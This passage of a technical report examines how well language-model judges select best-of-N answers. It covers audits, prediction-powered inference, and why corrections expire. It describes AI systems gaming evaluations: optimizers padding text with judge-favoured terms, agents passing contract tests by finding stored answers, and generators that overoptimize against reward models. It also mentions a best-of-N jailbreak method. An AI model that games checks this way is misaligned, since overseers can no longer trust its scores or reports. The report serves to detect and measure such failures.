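The highest-scoring answer's lead also does not indicate when to consult a stronger judge. On the same 500 prompts, its correlation with the benefit of consulting the reference labels was 0.01. Asking the judge for a confidence interval worked better, as the interval's width had a correlation of 0.26 with the benefit. If the system could consult the labels on a quarter of the prompts, choosing those with the widest intervals would achieve 26% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

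### Pairwise and pointwise judging

A *pointwise* judge scores each answer separately. A *pairwise* judge compares two answers and picks the better one, so it doesn't need a consistent scale. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports that pointwise ratings on a scale of 0 to 10 clustered between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discouraged this.

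Landesberg compared both methods on pairs of answers to the same prompt, which amounts to best-of-2. Recovery was 21.1% with pointwise scores and 61.2% with pairwise judgements. The pairwise judge could declare a tie only if it found the answers indistinguishable. The judge could therefore detect differences in quality that its separate scores did not show.

The advantage disappeared in a stricter test with four answers. Comparing every pair of four answers requires six judgements, while pointwise scoring requires four. Landesberg also simulated a version with only four comparisons, to match the token use of pointwise scoring. The table shows recovery.

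| Judge | Pointwise | All six comparisons | Four comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-mini (100 prompts) | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 (40 prompts) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Pairwise judging did worse with both models, and the full set of comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. The samples are small, and oddly, six comparisons did worse than four. An earlier analysis of the main data had suggested a recovery of 51.3% for pairwise judging with four answers, but only 0.02% of the prompts had all six comparisons.

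Other research is also divided on whether pairwise or pointwise judging works better. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) cites earlier findings that pairwise judgements can agree with human preferences more closely than pointwise scores. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) found that pointwise scoring tended to work better and cost less. Its pointwise method averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The resulting fractional scores avoid many ties, which may explain part of the difference.

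Pairwise judging can also introduce errors. Sood notes that language-model judges can favor an answer because of its position, and that direct comparison can amplify some biases. Asking about every pair in both orders helps to control for position but doubles the number of judgments. At N = 64 there are 2,016 pairs, so comparing them all is rarely practical, although a knockout tournament needs only 63 comparisons.

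### Other judges and other data

Landesberg repeated the pointwise test with five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Ties | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
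| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

The within-prompt correlation was lower than the overall correlation for every judge, and it predicted recovery to within six percentage points. It predicted recovery less reliably in two other collections of answers. Their within-prompt correlations were nearly equal, at 0.63 and 0.62, but recovery was 86.7% in the first and 49.5% in the second, so recovery is worth measuring directly.

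Maths problems have known answers, so they provide a test that doesn't depend on another model's judgement. On 512 such problems, the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was about 30%. The two correlations were closer here because 70% of the variation in correctness was within prompts.

Ordinary best-of-N draws all its candidates from one generator, but the main test used four sources. According to Landesberg and Narayan's description of the underlying benchmark, two used the same Llama model with the same instructions, the third changed the instructions, and the fourth was a larger Llama model. Answers drawn repeatedly from one generator may be harder to tell apart. Landesberg tested such answers on 24 prompts, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2 providing the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The sample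 is too small for a reliable estimate, but this test is the part of the audit closest to how people use best-of-N.

Including obviously bad answers makes a judge look much better. When Landesberg added answers from the benchmark's fifth source, a model instructed to be unhelpful, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%. Sood's sample of 49 answer pairs, each pair answering the same prompt, shows the same effect. The judge was right on 22 of the 26 pairs it did not rate as ties (84.6%), but 18 of those 22 included an answer from the unhelpful model. Of the 29 pairs without such an answer, it rated 21 as ties and was right on four of the other eight.

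### Doubts about the judge and the labels

The judge in the main test may not have been GPT-5. Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark used GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, as the judge and GPT-5 for the reference labels, and Sood describes the public sample the same way. Landesberg could have rescored the answers with GPT-5, but the results fit the cheaper model better. GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% in the 40-prompt test, compared with 21.0% for the supposed GPT-5 judge in the main test. GPT-4.1-nano, tested separately against labels from GPT-5.2, had correlations of 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main judge's 0.47 and 0.27. However, its recovery was only 2%. The 21.0% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-5 can select answers.

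If GPT-5 produced the reference labels, the high scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 may also partly reflect mistakes they share with the labels, as can happen when a judge and gold model are related.

The labels probably contain random errors too. In the earlier benchmark, GPT-5 scored each answer once, with settings that allowed its score to vary between runs. Such errors lower the within-prompt correlation even if the judge is right. They also make perfect selection look better than it is, because the highest label is partly due to luck, so recovery measured against these labels could be too low. *The Winner’s Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) describes the same problem when developers choose among prompts by their accuracy on a small test set. The winning prompt's score overstates its accuracy on new data.

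### A noisy judge and an exploited judge

A noisy judge makes errors in no consistent direction, while an exploited judge consistently overrates some kind of answer. Both can inflate the winners' scores, but their effects differ greatly as N grows.

The kettle shop could use either of two judges. The noisy judge follows the bell-curve model with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27. The exploited judge picks a reply with invented page numbers whenever there is one, and otherwise picks the best reply. These exploits make up 0.5% of replies. Suppose that an exploit is as far below the average reply in quality as the best reply is above it, and that the ten honest types are equally good on average.

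| N | Recovery: noisy judge | Recovery: exploited judge | Effective number of types: noisy judge | Effective number of types: exploited judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 27% | 96% | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 27% | 45% | 10.2 | 9.6 |
| 1,024 | 27% | −99% | about 10.2 | 1.05 |

The noisy judge misses most of the possible gain at every N, but drawing more answers never makes its choices worse. Diversity statistics don't reveal the problem, because the answers it picks are about as varied as random picks. The exploited judge looks excellent in a best-of-4 test but becomes harmful in large pools. An audit like Landesberg's can therefore reveal a noisy judge but could easily miss a rare exploit, so it is safest to test a judge at the N the system will use.

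Landesberg studied only one round of selection with a fixed judge. If a developer retrained the generator on the winners, random errors by the judge would mostly slow the generator's improvement. But a judge's preference too small to notice among four answers could build up over many rounds, as the page numbers did in the retraining example.

Frequent ties, or scores that change when the judge scores the same answers again, can suggest a noisy judge without any labels. But a judge can also give precise, repeatable scores that have little to do with quality. Detecting this requires labels on the competing answers as well as the winners. In Landesberg's data, labels on the winners alone would show an average quality of about 78, but not that answers averaging 85 were available for the same prompts. Landesberg estimated that labelling all four answers for a random tenth of the prompts would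 have been enough to show that the judge was weak. The estimated recovery was 23.2%, with a confidence interval of 17.3% to 29.1%.

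## Checking the judge's choices against human labels

Landesberg's reference labels came from a language model, so his audit could not detect mistakes that the judge and that model share. Human labels can reveal such mistakes but are expensive, so a team that can afford only a few hundred needs to choose carefully which answers people label.

### An audit of 6,642 flagged outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a large human check of safety judges, models that decide whether an output is harmful. Researchers use these judges to measure how often a chatbot complies with harmful requests. A false positive here is a harmless output that the judge flags as harmful.

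The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and collected outputs from four open-weight models using five prompting methods. A judge, StrongREJECT, scored each output from 0 to 1. People then labelled the outputs that scored above 0.5, using 1 for outright refusal up to 5 for full compliance, and a label of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and used the labelling service Labelbox for another 4,272.

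Some of the paper's numbers conflict. The two batches add up to 6,642, the total in the abstract, so the figure of 6,442 elsewhere is probably a typo. The paper also counts 1,437 harmful outputs and 5,205 harmless ones, but gives these as 78% and 22%. The counts imply the reverse, and they fit the rest of the paper better because it reports fewer outputs at each higher level of the scale. Levels 3 to 5, the harmful ones, can therefore hold at most 60% of the outputs.

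When StrongREJECT flagged an output as harmful, human labellers agreed only about 22% of the time. This is the judge's precision, pooled over all models and methods. The labelling rule was lenient towards the judge, since it counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the content was wrong.

The researchers also reviewed 90 of the Labelbox assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, if those 90 had the same mix of verdicts as the full set, a labeller who marked everything harmless would have agreed with about 78% of them.

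### Near chance, but only on flagged outputs

The paper's main claim is that safety judges do little better than chance. The researchers tested this by running four other judges on 2,746 of the labelled outputs, half of them harmful. The paper gives two figures for average accuracy, 53% and 57%. A different threshold would not have helped much. For one judge, on outputs from one model, a random harmful output scored above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the prompting method.

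The near-chance result applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, because people labelled no others. This left out most of the plain refusals, which judges recognize easily. For example, a judge that classified 900 of 900 plain refusals and 55 of 100 flagged outputs correctly would be 95.5% accurate overall but 55% accurate on the flagged outputs. The audit also cannot show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

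For best-of-N, however, the judge's accuracy matters only on highly scored answers, because selection returns only those. The four other judges served as held-out judges for StrongREJECT's choices, and they barely distinguished its correct verdicts from its mistakes.

### Correcting for precision

One of the prompting methods is a form of best-of-N that draws up to 10,000 outputs per request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, this method had the highest success rate according to the judge. After the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision, it had the lowest.

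The kettle shop could see the same reversal if its judge also marked each winning reply as acceptable or not. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of winners at N = 64 and 80% at N = 4. Employees check samples of the accepted replies and find that 60% are right at N = 64 and 90% at N = 4. Multiplying the two percentages for each pool gives corrected rates of 57% at N = 64 and 72% at N = 4, so the smaller pool is better.

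This correction counts only replies that the judge accepted. If some rejected replies were right, the true rates are higher, and the shop would have to label some of the rejected replies to find out. The correction also needs a separate precision for each N, because using the same precision for both would not change which N has the higher rate.

### When judges agree

Agreement among several judges is easier to obtain than human labels, but it doesn't guarantee that a verdict is correct. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on several requests but were mostly wrong. The paper measures agreement as 1 − H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of the split between "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts. With four judges, a unanimous verdict scores 1, a three-to-one split scores 0.19 and an even split scores 0.

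Their mistakes also overlapped on individual outputs. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on outputs that the other three all got wrong. If the judges made independent mistakes, these two figures would be about equal. Errors in the human labels may explain part of the drop, because a wrong label makes every correct judge look wrong.

### How many labels an audit needs

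Auditors should label randomly chosen winners at the N the system uses. In the kettle example, 0.5% of the generator's replies cite an invented page, but 7.7% of winners do at N = 16. If an employee checks 50 random winners, the chance that none of them cites an invented page is 0.923^50, or about 2%. Fifty labels from the candidate pool or from a smaller N would be much less useful.

| Source of the 50 labels | Share of exploits | Chance of finding none |
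| --- | --- | --- |
| Random candidates | 0.5% | 78% |
| Winners at N = 4 | 2.0% | 37% |
| Winners at N = 16 | 7.7% | 2% |
| Winners at N = 64 | 27% | below 0.001% |

These figures hold only if the employee recognizes every exploit. An employee who looked up only half of the cited pages would find no exploits at N = 16 about 14% of the time.

Finding no exploits in a sample doesn't prove there are none. If the true rate is r, the probability that n random labels are all clean is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% gives a conventional 95% upper limit on r of roughly 3/n. A rate of about 3% is therefore still plausible after 100 clean labels, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 clean labels.

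Measuring how common an exploit is takes more labels than discovering it. If 4 of 50 winners are exploits, the observed rate is 8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 19%.

An audit of winners is no substitute for the labelled candidates that the within-prompt correlation and HedgeTune require.

### Labelling the cluster that grew fastest

Diversity statistics cannot tell a good type of answer from a bad one, but they can help the shop decide which replies to label:

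1. Take the winners for 1,000 emails, and one random candidate from each of the same pools.
2. Sort all 2,000 replies into clusters.
3. Find the cluster whose share has grown most from the random picks to the winners.
4. Label a random sample of the winners in that cluster, and another random sample of the remaining winners.

At N = 16, about 77 of the 1,000 winners are exploits. Suppose a cluster of replies that mention the manual contains 100 winners but only 35 random picks. Seventy of the exploits are in this cluster, and the other seven are among the remaining 900 winners. An employee labels 50 winners from the cluster and 50 from the rest, and finds 35 exploits, all in the cluster.

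Treating all 100 labels equally would give an exploit rate of 35%, which is far too high because the employee deliberately oversampled the cluster, where exploits were common. Each label therefore needs a weight of 1 divided by the reply's chance of being labeled. Half of the winners in the cluster were labeled, so each of these labels counts for 2 replies. Each label outside the cluster counts for 18. The estimate is (35 × 2 + 0 × 18)/1,000, or 7.0%, close to the true 7.7%.

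In this example, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for 100 labels spread randomly over all the winners. Random labeling would need more than 400 labels to match the weighted estimate's precision. The employee is also more likely to notice what is wrong after reading 35 similar exploits than after reading seven or eight.

The labels outside the cluster are still necessary. A single exploit among them would have raised the estimate by 1.8 percentage points, and even with none found in 50, the rate there could be as high as 6%. If the judge overrated a confident tone, the affected replies might be spread over every cluster. The employee must also choose replies at random within each group. If she picks the ones that look suspicious, their chance of selection is unknown and the estimate can't be weighted correctly.

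The same procedure can resolve a false alarm. With the perfect judge described earlier, the fastest-growing cluster would be the only type of reply that is complete. Fifty labels would show that these replies are right, so the shop could accept the loss of diversity.

### Correcting the judge's average

Labels can also correct the judge's estimate of average quality. The standard method is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It combines a few labelled answers with many that only the judge has scored:

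estimate = judge's mean on the unlabelled answers + mean of (human label − judge score) on the labelled ones.

Suppose the judge gives 1,000 unlabelled winners an average of 88 out of 100. On another 100 winners, the judge's average is 87 and the employees' is 79. The employees' average is 8 points lower, so the estimate is 88 − 8 = 80. This is one point higher than the labels alone would give, because the labelled replies happened to have slightly lower judge scores than the rest.

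For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is right on average for any number of labels, provided both groups are independent samples of the same kind of answer. The judge can be heavily biased, but a bad judge makes the estimate noisier. With n unlabelled and m labelled answers, the standard error is

√(V_J/n + V_D/m),

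where V_J is the variance of the judge scores and V_D is the variance of the differences between labels and scores.

Suppose the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and the labels have a standard deviation of 20. With 100 labels alone, the standard error is 2.0 points. Adding the judge's scores on 1,000 more winners reduces it to 1.2 if scores and labels have a correlation of 0.9, and to 1.8 if the correlation is 0.47, the judge's overall correlation in Landesberg's main test. Below a correlation of about 0.27, adding the judge's scores increases the standard error.

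A refinement called PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. The estimate is the mean label plus λ times the difference between the judge's means on the unlabelled and labelled answers. In the example, this is 79 + λ(88 − 87). *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that, with enough labels, PPI++ is at least as good as using the labels alone.

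Best-of-N reduces the benefit of combining judge scores with human labels because the winners all have high scores. If the scores were identical, they would cancel out of the estimate, leaving the ordinary average of the labels. The judge can still help if its scores reflect differences between easy and hard prompts.

Very small samples are a problem for all these methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites evidence that prediction-powered inference can do worse than ordinary statistics when there are very few labels, and its software requires at least 15. That minimum is much too low for finding exploits, because even if none of the 15 labels shows an exploit, the true rate could still be as high as 18%.

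### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan's method adds a step before the correction. It uses the labelled answers to fit a curve that converts each judge score into an expected label, and a higher score never gives a lower expected label. An optional version also accounts for answer length, in case the judge overrates long answers. The method then averages the converted scores and adds the mean difference between the labels and the converted scores. It calculates each difference with a curve fitted without that answer, because fitting the curve to the answer's own label could make the difference misleadingly small. When sampling is uneven, as in the cluster example, the method needs the same kind of weights.

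Landesberg and Narayan tested this on 4,961 prompts. With raw judge scores, the usual 95% confidence intervals never contained the true average in 50 repetitions, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. The ranking of the five sources of answers improved less, from 90.9% of pairs in the right order with raw scores to 94.4% with the version that accounted for length. GPT-5 provided the labels, so these results support the statistical correction but are little evidence of how well judges agree with people.

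Correcting the average score with human labels doesn't change which outputs the judge picked. The shop learns how good those outputs are, and then has to decide whether to lower N, repair the judge or stop using it.

### Why a correction expires

A correction reflects the judge's average error on one mixture of answers, and increasing N changes that mixture. Suppose employees would give honest replies an average score of 80 and replies with invented pages an average of 20, while the judge gives them 85 and 95.

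| N | Exploits among winners | Judge's mean | Employees' mean | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5% | 85.1 | 79.7 | −5.4 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 85.8 | 75.4 | −10.4 |
| 64 | 27% | 87.7 | 63.5 | −24.2 |

If the shop measured the correction at N = 16 and kept using it at N = 64, it would estimate the average quality at 77.3. This looks like a small improvement on 75.4, but the true average has fallen to 63.5.

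A new generator can have the same effect. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 labels from each new system and testing whether the mean difference between labels and converted scores is still zero. In their experiment, the correction fitted to one system passed this test on three others. It failed on the model instructed to be unhelpful, whose answers it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That failure was easy to detect, but a mean near zero can hide errors that cancel out, so Landesberg and Narayan also suggest checking each tenth of the score range separately. The top tenth matters most for best-of-N.

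Reusing an old correction can give a less accurate estimate than using no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the judge made the same errors on both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval from 19.4 to 49.3.

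The correction in that test divides by *Youden's J*, which is the share of right answers the judge accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that guesses has 0. The judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When J is near 0.1, dividing by it turns an error of 2 percentage points into one of 20. Even fresh labels may not make the comparison reliable when a judge is this poor. PPI++ with separate labels for each model got the direction right, but put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

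The estimate also depends on the mix of prompts in the labelled set. In another test, Landesberg and Narayan used pairs of answers in which people preferred the first about 51% of the time. When they fitted their curve to a labelled set where this share was 30%, the estimate was 0.14 too low, and when the share was 70%, it was 0.14 too high. The method that divides by J had almost no bias here, because it requires only that the judge's error rates stay the same. However, it was much less precise than the fitted curve when the labelled and unlabelled sets matched.

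Finally, a correction applies only to the exact judge tested. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the examples in a judge's instructions. When most of the examples were acceptances, the accuracy the judge measured for the same answers rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark of video questions. An equally strong skew towards rejections left the judge close to the human consensus.

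### Prompt-optimization loops in production

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes what happened when automatic systems optimized against judges for months in production. The systems reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and assessed code. In these systems, one language model rewrites another's instructions, and a program keeps the new version if its score does not fall. The program selects instructions instead of answers, but it can favor a judge's mistakes just as best-of-N selection can.

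One judge checked whether a model's explanations matched those of human contract reviewers. The optimizer changed the instructions so that every explanation began with the same passage, filled with terms the judge favored. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. A check for repeated wording would probably have caught this exploit, but it could not have shown that precision was unchanged.

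In another system, a judge of code quality was tuned until it agreed exactly with human scores on 80% of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54, the same judge reached only 51.9%. Senior engineers had scored only the first 15, and a model tuned to imitate them labelled the other 39, so the lower figure mostly measures agreement with that model. The 80% figure is also imprecise. Agreement on 12 of 15 has a 95% confidence interval from 52% to 96%, before accounting for the judge having been tuned on those cases.

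Human labels can be corrupted before they reach the system. In one case, a data-processing error reversed some of the reviewers' decisions, so clauses they had rejected were labeled acceptable. The optimizer then deleted correct tax rules from the instructions because doing so improved agreement with the faulty labels.

Wahi recommends adding a test case that no honest system can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. An accidental case of this kind exposed agents that had found stored answers on the computer. They passed all 47 contract tests, compared with 68.1% without access to the files.

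Wahi also recommends keeping some cases hidden from the optimizer. In his largest test, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for tuning and by 10.5 points on 19 hidden ones. He considers this good evidence that the improvement was general. But the rise on the hidden cases amounts to only two more passes, and repeating an unchanged test could move the result by one.

This is a practitioner's account, not a controlled study. It reports single runs of internal systems built on one model family, with no public data. Wahi repeats the rise from 23.1% to 80.0% in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, but this is not independent confirmation. The account is good evidence that these failures happen, but it does not show how often.

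### Collecting new labels after each round

If a correction stops working whenever the generator changes, a developer who keeps training must keep collecting labels. Meta did this for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). People compared pairs of answers in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, Meta gathered comparisons of answers from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on answers unlike its training data. The collection grew to more than 1.4 million comparisons.

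In the early rounds of fine-tuning, Meta trained its largest model on best-of-N winners. It held back 1,000 human comparisons from every batch to test the reward models on labels they had not seen in training. But the compared answers came from ordinary sampling of two model variants rather than from best-of-N selection, so the test could miss errors that mainly affect the highest-scoring answers.

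In tests, the helpfulness reward model agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs where they had called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% where the difference was negligible or unclear. The lower figure matters because the best candidates in a large pool may often differ only slightly.

Training only on recent winners made the third version worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming lines in poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier rounds to the training data and reported considerable improvements, but gave no figures.

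Meta continued to refresh the models that produced its comparisons. For preference data on images, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a pool of recent models that the developers updated every week. Neither report compares fresh labels with old ones while keeping everything else the same, so neither measures how much refreshing reduces reward hacking.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated relabelling under controlled conditions. In each of four rounds, the current generator wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new judge on the labels, followed by a new generator against that judge. The generator had 410 million parameters and the judges at most 160 million.

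Overoptimization weakened with each round, and the gold scores rose. For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after three rounds. Every version still showed a little overoptimization after the fourth round. As in other experiments with a gold model, people might have found more overoptimization than the gold scores showed.

Training each judge on the labels from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the newest labels or on a fixed-size sample. Older labels may stop a new judge from repeating mistakes they corrected in earlier judges. But using all the labels also gave the last judge about four times as many comparisons as the first, so some of the benefit may come from having more data.

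The choice of starting generator also mattered. Starting each round from the original fine-tuned model was reliable but limited how much the generator could improve. When the researchers instead continued training generators from earlier rounds, these often failed to recover from early overoptimization, even with a newly trained judge.
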